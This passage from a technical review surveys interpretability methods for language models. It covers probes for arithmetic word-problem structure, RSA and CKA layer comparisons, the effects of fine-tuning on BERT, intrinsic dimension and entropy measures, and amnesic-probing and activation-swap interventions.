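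In a 20-layer version, the lower layers identified necessary quantities one or two steps from the question, while higher layers were better at finding those further away. Deep, narrow models also solved the problems better than shallow, wide ones. A 20-layer model with 576 numbers per hidden state averaged 94% across the tests, compared with 69% for a 4-layer model with 1,920 numbers per hidden state and about twice as many parameters. This suggests that the model follows chains of dependencies partly layer by layer.

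Some of the probe's errors matched the model's. On problems with a newly chosen question, the model sometimes reached the right answer but calculated quantities it did not need. The probe was right about only 17% to 49% of these quantities, compared with about 90% or more of all quantities. It usually classed them as necessary.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model works out all the dependencies before it receives a question. Their probe does not quite establish this, because the frozen model processes the added names through all its layers and might work out the dependency only then, from sentences it has stored separately. The result does show that the trained model can determine the dependency when given two names. Like the BERT solver of Li and colleagues, this model was trained on solutions to the problems, so we cannot infer from it which layers would encode problem structure after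 ordinary pretraining.

### Operations, plans and strategies

Several studies look for operations or plans in models trained on ordinary text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe at every layer to identify the operation in each step of a written GSM8K solution. The probe uses the hidden state at the end of the step. By then the model has usually written the calculation, including a plus or minus sign, so the probe may only have to recover that symbol. The study randomly assigns 80% of the data to training and 20% to testing, so steps from one problem could appear in both sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this problem by assigning whole questions to one of five folds, so no probe is tested on a chain of reasoning it was trained on.

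A probe for the answer does not measure structure, because problems with different structures can have the same answer. Problems A and C both come to 7, but so would a problem about 3 apples and 4 more. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) uses a probe of this kind to recover the result that a model is about to write in a word problem. The probe's accuracy rises sharply between layers 15 and 20 and reaches about 92%.

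Cheng and colleagues avoid training a probe at all. At each layer, they take the hidden state h of the last token and calculate how strongly it favours a particular next word t:

logit(t) = W_U[t] · LN(h)

where LN is the model's final normalisation and W_U[t] is the vector that the model uses to score t as output. They did this for "+", "add" and similar words on 3,600 problems from 1,200 templates with varied stories and verbs. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the right operation began to stand out at the last token in layers 13 and 14. The numbers followed in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. Their experiments with copied hidden states point to the same layers.

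Because this method learns nothing from the problems, it cannot memorise a story. However, it detects an operation only when the hidden state points towards a word for it. The operation becomes visible at the last token in layers 13 and 14, but the model may have worked it out earlier and encoded it in another form or at another token, such as "eats" in a subtraction problem. The model could also get the operation from the verb, since the matched examples differ in words such as "buys" and "eats".

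Probes for plans need similar checks against simple explanations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) probes hidden states for words a model will write later, such as the rhyme at the end of the next line. For ordinary text, it compares the probes with a baseline that uses only word frequencies. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses the hidden state at the last token of a prompt to predict whether a model's program will work. Prompt length alone predicts this better than chance, so the study removes the effect of length from the hidden states and finds that most of the signal remains.

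Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, probed for a solution strategy, which is closer to problem structure. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function and an output, and trained it to find inputs that produce that output. The model could work backwards through the function or try one input after another. Some functions make one strategy more common, so a probe at layer 21 could predict the strategy from the function alone. They therefore compared the probe with a null condition that keeps each function's strategy frequencies unchanged. A word-problem probe needs the same kind of comparison if some stories usually involve subtraction.

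### Testing on unseen stories

A design based on the four problems removes this link between story and structure. A researcher writes 100 stories, each in a subtraction version and an addition version, and uses the same sets of numbers in both. The two versions differ only in a verb, such as "eats" or "picks", and end with the same question. Neither the topic nor the numbers then predict the equation.

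The verb in a story still indicates which operation the problem needs. If a probe learns that "eats" means subtraction in the apple story and "loses" means subtraction in the tank story, it can get new problems about apples and tanks right from those two words alone. So the researcher trains the probe on 80 of the stories and tests it both on those stories with new numbers and on the other 20 stories, whose verbs never occurred in training.

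Suppose a probe at layer 4 is right 90% of the time on familiar stories and 55% of the time on new ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Its advantage over guessing falls from 40 points to 5 on new stories, so most of what it learned applies only to the stories in its training data. A random split of the problems would have hidden this, because every story would have appeared in both the training and test sets.

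The remaining 5 points may also be chance. If each new story appears in both versions with ten sets of numbers each, the test has 400 problems. But a probe that relies on the verb will tend to get all ten copies of a text right or all ten wrong, so the test has only about 40 independent cases. Its standard error is then about 8 points, compared with 2.5 if all 400 problems were independent.

Three baselines help interpret such scores. A bag-of-words classifier, trained only on word counts, shows what score vocabulary alone can reach. A probe on the averaged vectors of layer 0 shows what the word embeddings add, and one on an untrained copy of the model shows what the architecture contributes. The following numbers are also invented.

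| Input to the probe | Familiar stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88% | 50% |
| Layer 0, averaged | 89% | 54% |
| Untrained model, layer 8 | 85% | 51% |
| Pretrained model, layer 4 | 90% | 55% |
| Pretrained model, layer 8 | 90% | 75% |

On familiar stories, every row looks successful, and layers 4 and 8 do equally well. On new stories, word counts are useless because the verbs are new. Layer 0 does slightly better, at 54%, since the embedding of an unseen verb such as "spends" may resemble that of "loses". Layer 4 does no better than layer 0. Compared with that 54%, only layer 8 clearly encodes something that carries over to other stories.

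In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Ravichander and others trained on BERT to decide whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "dog". The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 if training had included one of the two words, but below 0.60 if both were new.

Even success on new stories might depend on verbs with similar meanings, such as "eats" and "loses". Some problems in SVAMP allow a stricter test. In one example, Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. In the first version Jack gives 3 pens to Mary, in the second Mary gives 3 pens to Jack, and both ask how many pens Jack has now. The first version requires 8 - 3 and the second 8 + 3, but they contain the same words. A classifier that uses only word counts must give both the same label, so it scores exactly 50% on such pairs. Any accuracy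 above 50% must come from information about who gives pens to whom.

The stories in these pairs also need to be absent from the probe's training data. Patel and colleagues took this precaution when they trained solvers on part of SVAMP, keeping all variants of each original problem in the same fold. Their best solver reached about 65% accuracy.

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, uses both unseen test cases and a word-count baseline to study how two reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, represent mathematical structures such as groups and rings. Gangloff represented each concept by the average hidden state on texts about it minus the average over all concepts. These vectors reflected how closely two structures are related, but word statistics from the same texts did so at least as well. After Gangloff removed the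 part that word statistics could explain, nothing of this relationship remained.

A trained probe captured information that the words alone did not. It predicted whether an object is an instance of a structure, as the integers are an instance of a ring. On structures absent from its training data, its AUROC was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one. The same probe on word counts scored 0.20, far below 0.5, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The words were misleading here, as nearby nouns are for a probe of subject-verb agreement.

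## Whole-layer comparisons and the effect of fine-tuning

Li and colleagues' maps don't show how much of the grouping by equation existed in BERT before it learned to write equations. Comparing each layer of the trained solver with the same layer of the original model would reveal this. Several measures compare all the vectors in a layer at once, and researchers have used them to find where fine-tuning changes BERT.

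### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two layers by how similar texts are to one another in each. Comparing the layers' vectors number by number often makes no sense, because dimension 5 of one layer has no fixed counterpart in another layer or another model. For RSA, a researcher takes each layer's vectors for the same n texts and calculates the similarity of every pair of texts within that layer. This gives one list of n(n - 1)/2 numbers per layer. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists, so it is high if texts that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

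In the toy layer from earlier sections, where A = (10, 1), B = (10, -1), C = (-10, 1) and D = (-10, -1), the four word problems form six pairs. The cosine is 0.98 for the two pairs with the same story, -0.98 for the two with the same equation, and -1 for the two that share neither. If fine-tuning multiplied the second coordinate, which carries the equation, by 10, the same-story and same-equation pairs would all have a cosine of 0, and the RSA score between the old layer and the new one would be 0.51.

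### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also starts from the similarities between texts. If K contains the similarities of all pairs in one layer and L those in the other, then

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n - 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

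H is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. In the most common version, linear CKA, similarity is the dot product. If X and Y are the two layers' matrices, with one row per text and each column centred, the formula becomes

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating all of a layer's vectors or multiplying them by the same number does not change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure, is unaffected by all three changes. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure with this property gives the same result whatever a layer contains, if the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are texts. BERT-base has 768 dimensions and Li and colleagues' forty pairs contain at most 80 problems, so they could not have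 used CCA to compare layers.

The toy layer shows what the two scores register and what they miss.

| Change to the toy layer | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equation coordinate deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equation coordinate multiplied by 10 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Equation multiplied by 10, story divided by 10 | -0.48 | 0.02 |

Deleting the equation leaves both scores above 0.999, although no probe could then distinguish subtraction from addition. A score near 1 therefore means that whatever dominates the distances in one layer also dominates them in the other, not that the two layers contain the same information.

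Outliers can also dominate CKA. Suppose 100 problems each have a coordinate of 1 or -1 in two layers, and the values in one layer are unrelated to those in the other, so CKA is 0. Adding a single problem with the value 20 on a separate coordinate in both layers raises CKA to 0.94. BERT's rogue dimensions, which take extreme values at full stops and at the start of a text, could raise CKA in the same way if the sample mixes different kinds of token. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses related failures. Moving a subset of the points can change the score sharply, and one can manipulate CKA without changing what a network does.

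The same paper warns that CKA scores rise towards 1 when there are more dimensions than examples. For two layers of unrelated random numbers, the expected score is roughly p/(p + n), where p is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. With 768 dimensions, that is about 0.91 for 80 problems and about 0.13 for 5,000 examples. The bias is smaller for real vectors because they vary mostly along a few directions. A debiased version of the formula removes it. RSA avoids this particular problem because it leaves out each text's similarity to itself.

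CKA scores also depend on how similarity between inputs is measured. Instead of the dot product, CKA can use a kernel that gives weight mainly to close neighbours. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that, for vision models, scores from such a kernel varied more with the choice of images than dot-product scores did, even with 30,000 images instead of 10,000.

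### The layers that fine-tuning changes

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) used RSA to compare BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), marking the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and linking each word to the word it depends on (dependency parsing). The researchers calculated cosine similarities for 5,000 random tokens from Wikipedia and averaged the results over three separately pretrained BERT models.

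The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task. Above them, the tasks differed:

- MNLI changed the model least. The second-to-last layer still had an RSA score of 0.84 with its pretrained version.
- After SQuAD training, the layers stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply.
- Parsing changed the model from layers 4 and 5 upwards.

RSA alone can't show whether these changes matter for the task, so Merchant and colleagues also froze the bottom layers and fine-tuned only the rest. MNLI accuracy held up unless they also froze the last two layers. SQuAD performance dropped significantly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing performance dropped with fewer layers frozen. In a separate test, they removed the upper layers. Three layers were enough to come close to full accuracy on MNLI and five on SQuAD, which suggests that most examples in these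 datasets need fairly shallow processing.

They also trained probes for eight linguistic properties before and after fine-tuning. Most scores fell by less than 3 points. The score for semantic roles fell 2.9 points after fine-tuning on SQuAD, while the score for phrase labels rose 4.4 points after fine-tuning on parsing. For comparison, probes that used only BERT's input embeddings scored 6 to 24 points below probes on the full pretrained model, so fine-tuning left most of this information in place.

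Other studies support the general pattern, though its extent varies. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their pretrained geometry after fine-tuning. *Diagnosing Transformers* (2023) applied RSA to several BERT-like models fine-tuned to classify pathology reports. Clinical BioBERT changed least and TNLR changed most, probably because their pretraining texts resembled the reports to different degrees.

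The lower layers of a fine-tuned BERT are close to those of the original, so Li and colleagues' finding that wording dominates the lower layers of their solver probably holds for pretrained BERT too. The solver groups problems by equation in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most, so that finding may not hold for pretrained BERT.

Writing equations was not among the three tasks, and fine-tuning on it could change more layers than fine-tuning on MNLI did. Merchant and colleagues suggest that parsing changed so many layers because its output is a tree. The solver's output is also a tree. They also found that fine-tuning changed the vectors much more for texts like those in the training data than for Wikipedia sentences. Li and colleagues tested their solver on word problems, the kind of text for which its vectors would have changed most.

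### Linguistic information lost in fine-tuning

*Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2020) found larger losses after fine-tuning than Merchant's group did. The researchers probed the [CLS] vector of BERT-base for 68 properties of a sentence, including its length, its mix of word types and the depth of its syntax tree. Each probe predicted a number and was scored by the rank correlation between predicted and actual values. The researchers then fine-tuned ten copies of BERT on English essays, training each copy to distinguish essays by native speakers of Italian from essays by native speakers of one other language. They then repeated all the probes.

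The scores fell mainly in the upper layers, and they fell furthest when the two native languages were closely related. These are some of the last-layer drops for the copies that learned the easiest and the hardest distinction.

| Property | Korean or Italian | Spanish or Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| Sentence length | 0.018 | 0.052 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 0.014 | 0.056 |
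| Order of subject and verb | 0.016 | 0.065 |

The Korean copy classified 86% of sentences correctly and the Spanish copy 70%. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that the harder distinction required more task-specific information, which displaced general knowledge of the language. Many individual drops, including those for vocabulary, were not statistically significant. The drop for third-person singular verbs was significant for most language pairs and reached 0.17 for Spanish.

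The two studies are easier to reconcile because they used different vectors. The classifier that Miaschi and colleagues added to BERT takes the top [CLS] vector as input, so training acts on that vector directly. Merchant and colleagues probed the word vectors, which can keep information that [CLS] has lost.

In the solver, too, the decoder starts from [CLS]. If fine-tuning removed vocabulary information from [CLS], problems with the same equation could look more alike in the maps without any gain in structural information. A similar loss might contribute to the fall in the similarity curve for similarly worded problems, although that curve uses averaged word vectors, which probably lose less vocabulary information.

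### Grouping by subject and by answer

A model can also learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares how this few-shot prompting and fine-tuning affect the layers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models. It uses 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question, and models fine-tuned to about the same accuracy as they reached with five examples in the prompt.

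At each layer, the researchers searched for regions where the last token's vectors were unusually dense, using a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters set in advance. They compared the clusters with the questions' subjects, and then with the answer letters, using the adjusted Rand index. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of questions belongs together, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

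| Model | Subjects, no examples | Subjects, five examples | Answers, five examples | Answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | about 0.25 | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | below 0.18 | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

With five examples, the clusters matched subjects best at around layer 3 or 4 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 7 of 80 in the 70B model. At layer 4 of the smaller model, 75 of the 77 clusters consisted mostly of questions from one subject. The clusters matched answers only in the second half of the network. Two versions of Llama 3 8B with similar accuracy thus had very different geometry, since one grouped questions sharply by subject near the input and the other grouped them by answer near the output.

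The high values for subjects may depend a lot on the wording of the prompts. MMLU supplies only five worked examples per subject, so the five-example prompts for one subject probably all contain the same examples. The questions in a cluster would then share most of the text before them, and an early layer could group them by that text without encoding the subject. Neither label captures problem structure, since the subject is part of surface meaning and the answer letter doesn't show how the model reached it.

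Doimo and colleagues also measured the share of each question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning. In Llama 3 8B, this share fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17, and in the 70B model it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33. As in BERT, the later layers changed most. But fine-tuning also affected the earlier layers, since about half of a question's neighbours had changed even before the middle of the smaller model.

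### Separating pretraining from fine-tuning

An overall similarity score can't show whether the grouping by equation came from pretraining or from the solver's training. If layer 10 of the solver were very similar to layer 10 of the original model, the equation might have been prominent in both, or fine-tuning might have enlarged a small coordinate that encodes it without changing the score much. If the two layers were very different, the score wouldn't show what fine-tuning had changed.

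RSA is more useful when the researcher compares each layer with a list of labels instead of another layer. One list contains 1 for each pair of problems with the same story and 0 for every other pair. A second list labels pairs the same way according to whether they have the same equation. The correlations below are for the toy layer and two altered versions of it.

| Layer | Same story | Same equation |
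|---|---|---|
| Original toy layer | 1.00 | -0.49 |
| Equation multiplied by 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equation multiplied by 10, story divided by 10 | -0.49 | 1.00 |

An experiment could test whether fine-tuning creates the pattern by calculating both correlations at every layer of pretrained BERT and of the solver, using the same pooling and the same crossed problems, such as A to D. If the equation correlation already rises with depth in pretrained BERT, the solver inherited the pattern from pretraining.

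If the equation's score rises only in the solver, pretrained BERT still needs a probe, because the equation can be easy to decode even where its score is low, as in the original toy layer. If a probe on pretrained BERT works on unseen stories, that would show that fine-tuning enlarged something already present. If the probe fails there but works on the solver, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning created the equation information, at least in a form that is easy to read. It would also help to fine-tune another copy of BERT on the same problems for a different task, such as naming the topic, since any training on word problems might bring the problems within some groups closer together.

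### Intrinsic dimension

Some researchers have looked for the layers that hold abstract information without choosing labels in advance. They measure a property of each layer's geometry, then examine the layers where it peaks or dips. One such property is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point in the data. A curled sheet of paper occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two numbers give any position on it.

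One estimator needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In a space with many dimensions, there is far more room slightly further out, so the second neighbour tends to be hardly more distant than the first. If μ is the ratio r₂/r₁, the estimate for n points is

d = n / Σ log μ_i

If the second neighbour is typically 20% further away than the first, the estimated dimension is about 5.5. If it is only 5% further away, the estimate is about 20.

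Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured the intrinsic dimension of each layer in transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, the dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in roughly the first third of the layers, then fell to between 5 and 7. Proteins that share an ancestor but have very different sequences are a kind of shared structure under a different surface, and they were closest together in the low-dimensional layers. About 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours in those layers belonged to the same superfamily, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer. In the larger image models, the dimension had a local minimum at about 40% of the depth, and neighbouring images were most likely to show the same kind of object near that depth.

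Valeriani and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the layer at the minimum after the first peak. Their evidence for language was preliminary. In Llama 2 70B, sentences with neighbouring representations were most often both positive or both negative at the first of two minima.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) examined five decoder-only models with 32 layers each and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The study used the last token's vector from 20-token sequences of books, Wikipedia and other text. In four of the models, the dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, the peak came later, from layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words made the peak much smaller, and an untrained model had no peak.

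They linked the peak in dimension to abstraction with probes like those Jawahar and colleagues used on BERT. Sentence length and word content became harder to decode as the dimension rose, while probes for word order, odd words and clause order reached their best or near-best scores within the peak. In OPT, the peak and both changes in probe performance came later, which makes a coincidence less likely. Sequences that were nearest neighbours at the peak were far apart in the input layer. An earlier peak correlated with better next-word prediction (ρ = 0.65), but the 15 data points came from only five models.

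The two groups disagree about whether meaning is clearest during the peak in dimension or after it. Cheng and colleagues point out that they trained probes on the last token, whereas Valeriani's group averaged the token vectors and looked at nearest neighbours. These methods test different senses of "encode", since a probe can detect a property that has little effect on the distances between vectors. A property could become decodable while the dimension is high and dominate the distances only later, when the model has compressed other variation. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same model and texts.

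Doimo and colleagues' results fit neither account well. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension peaked around layer 16. Its peak value was 14 without examples, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. The clusters by subject were sharpest in layers well before this peak.

The order of words and clauses is also very different from the equation of a word problem. The peak may show where a model has finished analysing the sentence, but none of these studies tested whether the representations of two texts with the same problem structure become similar there.

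### Entropy

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for the middle layers. It tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. On nearly every task, an earlier layer did better than the last one, by an average of 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

To explain this, they measured entropy, which rises as a set of vectors spreads over more directions. If p_i is the share of the total squared length that lies along direction i, the entropy is

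S = -Σ p_i log p_i

Prompt entropy applies the formula to the tokens of one text. It fell sharply around the middle layers of Pythia, a decoder-only model, but stayed high throughout BERT. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next token filters out detail in its middle layers, which leaves vectors that are more useful for other tasks. The drop was deeper in larger Pythia models and grew during training. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) similarly reports a correlation of -0.43 between intermediate-layer entropy and MMLU performance in Llama 3 8B.

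But low entropy does not always go with better performance. Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions fine-tuned to produce text embeddings. Both versions became less sensitive to small changes in the text, but one had higher entropy than the original and the other had lower. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and written reasoning, kept higher entropy than ordinary Qwen2.5, which Skean and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model preserves more context for reasoning. If either a rise or a fall can count as an improvement, we can infer little from a layer's entropy alone. Repeating tokens in a prompt also lowered entropy in the middle layers, so entropy depends partly on wording.

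More fundamentally, entropy does not depend on what the directions mean. The same formula, applied to one vector per text, gives 0.06 for the toy layer, where the story dominates, and gives the same value if the story and equation coordinates are swapped. Intrinsic dimension has the same limitation. Either quantity can show that a layer has become simpler or more varied, but labels or matched problems are needed to tell whether the remaining variation reflects wording or structure.

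The strong results for middle layers also conflict with the weak scores for meaning that Rizwan and colleagues found in low-entropy layers in 2026. The choice of tasks may explain part of the conflict, since Skean and colleagues used classification, clustering and reranking, and Rizwan's group saw no dip on clustering or reranking. The two groups also used different models. We can infer little about the BERT solver from either result, because BERT has no comparable fall in entropy.

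Even the word "entropy" refers to different measurements. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated entropy in Llama 3.2 1B across 262,144 texts, using tokens at the same position in each text. By this estimate, deeper layers carried more information, with no dip in the middle layers.

### Different measures on the same models

Most of these studies are hard to compare because they use different models, texts and pooling, and measure different things. Jiang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by calculating three kinds of measure for 31 models on the same 30 tasks. The first is how sharply the main directions of variation turn from layer to layer. The second is how many of a text's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours in the next layer. The third is how closely the groups of texts in each layer match the groups in the final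 layer.

The main directions turned most sharply at 56% of model depth in encoders trained for embeddings, at 89% in decoder-based embedding models and at 78% in ordinary decoder-only models. In a 32-layer model, 78% is about layer 25, well after the high-dimensional layers that Cheng and colleagues describe. Neighbours were about equally stable in the early and late layers of the encoders, but became more stable towards the last layers of the other models.

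| Study | Measure | Models | Depth of the main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriani and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Image transformers | Minimum at about 40% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Four decoder-only language models | Peak from about 20% to 60% |
| Doimo and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Llama 3 8B | Peak at about 50% |
| Skean and colleagues | Prompt entropy | Pythia | Minimum near the middle |
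| Jiang and colleagues | Turning of the main directions | Six decoder-only language models | Peak at 78% |

Measures of overall similarity can disagree as well. Cheng and colleagues tried RSA, shared neighbours and CKA on their models, and of these only CKA gave results they could interpret. They preferred another measure, based on how highly the nearest neighbours in one layer rank in another.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether any measure could identify the layers that mattered least. They skipped the chosen layers in five of the models, without retraining, and recorded the average change in score on three tasks.

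| Rule for choosing layers to remove | 5% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | -4.8% | -12.1% |
| Main directions hardly move or turn | -2.1% | -21.3% |
| Nearest neighbours stay the same | -9.5% | -15.5% |
| Groups already resemble the final layer's | -5.1% | -6.1% |

Neighbour stability had predicted fairly well which embedding models would perform best, with an average rank correlation of 0.58 with their benchmark scores. But it was worse than random choice at identifying which layers the model could do without. A layer can leave nearly every text among the same neighbours and still make a change that the model's output depends on.

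## Changing a layer's representation and watching the output

A probe can accurately decode a property from a layer even if the model doesn't need that property for its task, so researchers have to intervene on the hidden states to show that the model uses it.

### Decodable properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training data in which a chosen property could not help the model with its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard collection, they took 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied. They trained one copy of the model on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

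Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences from each model's sentence vectors. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but the probes were 82.9% accurate on the model trained on ordinary pairs and 82.8% accurate on the model that had seen only the past tense. The same test for singular and plural subjects gave 79.5% and 78.8%.

Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that both models started with. When the researchers trained on the full collection from random word vectors, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In another test, the model had to compare the first letters of two artificial strings, and the letter "c" occurred at random in half of them. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task, but smaller networks kept less of this information.

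These models were older networks, not transformers, but BERT also starts from word vectors that carry a lot of information. Its layers could pass on the association between "eats" and a decrease even if nothing above them uses it.

### Erasing a property by projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT-base's hidden states and tested how well it could still predict words. Their procedure has four steps:

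1. Train a linear probe for the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For one direction w of length 1, the new hidden state is h - (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed states and repeat until probes do hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the changed states and compare its predictions with the original ones.

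In the toy layer from earlier sections, the probe for the equation uses w = (0, 1). Erasing this direction moves both A = (10, 1) and B = (10, -1) to (10, 0). If the model still outputs 7 for A and 17 for B, it must get the operation from somewhere else.

Removing anything from a hidden state can do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, with the words visible in the input. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

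| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
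| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy had practically no correlation with the effect of erasure (p = 0.87).

The result for dependencies is much less convincing. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing the same number at random was almost as harmful. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For both dependencies and fine-grained parts of speech, removing random dimensions did more damage than erasing the property.

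They then tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, the difference between the label's average vector and the average for all other labels. Erasing fine parts of speech now required removing 45 directions and lowered word accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after random removal. Erasing dependencies lowered it to 79.5%, compared with 94.0%. BERT's predictions seem to depend on both properties, but the loss for dependencies is about 15 points instead of the original 87. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, caused somewhat smaller losses than mean projection.

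Even a precise method also removes other information that correlates with the label. Suppose one coordinate encodes the operation and another encodes whether the verb suggests a decrease. If the two always agree in the data, every problem lies at (1, 1) or (-1, -1). The probe's direction is then (1, 1)/√2, and erasing it moves both points to (0, 0), which removes the information about the verb along with the operation. To erase one and keep the other, a researcher needs problems in which the two disagree.

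Elazar and colleagues checked whether the procedure had removed other information by adding the correct labels back and retraining the output component. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for dependencies. Recovery shows that the label is enough to repair the damage, but the procedure may still have removed other information.

Erasure also assumes that a model encodes a property along the same directions in different texts. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*. They found that changes from colder to warmer were arranged similarly for water words and for numerical temperatures, but the directions for one set were nearly perpendicular to those for the other. If models encode operations this way too, erasing the directions for subtraction learned from apple problems might leave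 subtraction intact in tank problems.

### The effect of erasure at each layer

Elazar and colleagues repeated the erasure at each BERT layer and let the layers above run normally. When the word BERT had to predict was masked, coarse part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes decoded it accurately only towards the top. Named entities mattered most at layer 4, the start of a phrase at layers 5 and 7, and its end at layer 6.

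When the word was visible, as it usually is in probing studies, removing part of speech or named entities caused the largest losses at layer 11 (41 and 31 percentage points, respectively). Probes could decode part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Tenney and colleagues had placed part of speech early in BERT-large, but in this test BERT-base depended on it most near the top. So the layer where a property is easiest to decode can be far from the layer where removing it does the most harm.

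A small effect at a lower layer is hard to interpret because later layers can compensate. When the words were visible, erasing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for erasure at higher layers. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the later layers could probably recover the part of speech from the remaining information about the word. When the words were masked, the later layers had much less of this information. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common label.

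These layer results come from the older erasure method. That method did pass the random-removal test for coarse part of speech in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' replication, so this part of the evidence is fairly solid.

### Swapping a state between two problems

Some interventions replace information in a hidden state instead of erasing it. For example, *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) describes changing what a hidden state encodes about relative clauses and measuring the effect on subject-verb agreement. The most direct way to replace information is to copy a hidden state from another text, as Lee and colleagues did with word analogies.

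Problems A and B have the same story and numbers, but A requires 12 - 5 and B requires 12 + 5. In a decoder-only model, a swap would work like this:

1. Run the model on B and store the hidden state of the final question mark at layer k.
2. Run it on A, but replace the question mark's state at layer k with the one from B.
3. Let the layers above k run normally and record the probabilities of 7 and 17.
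4. Repeat this for every k.

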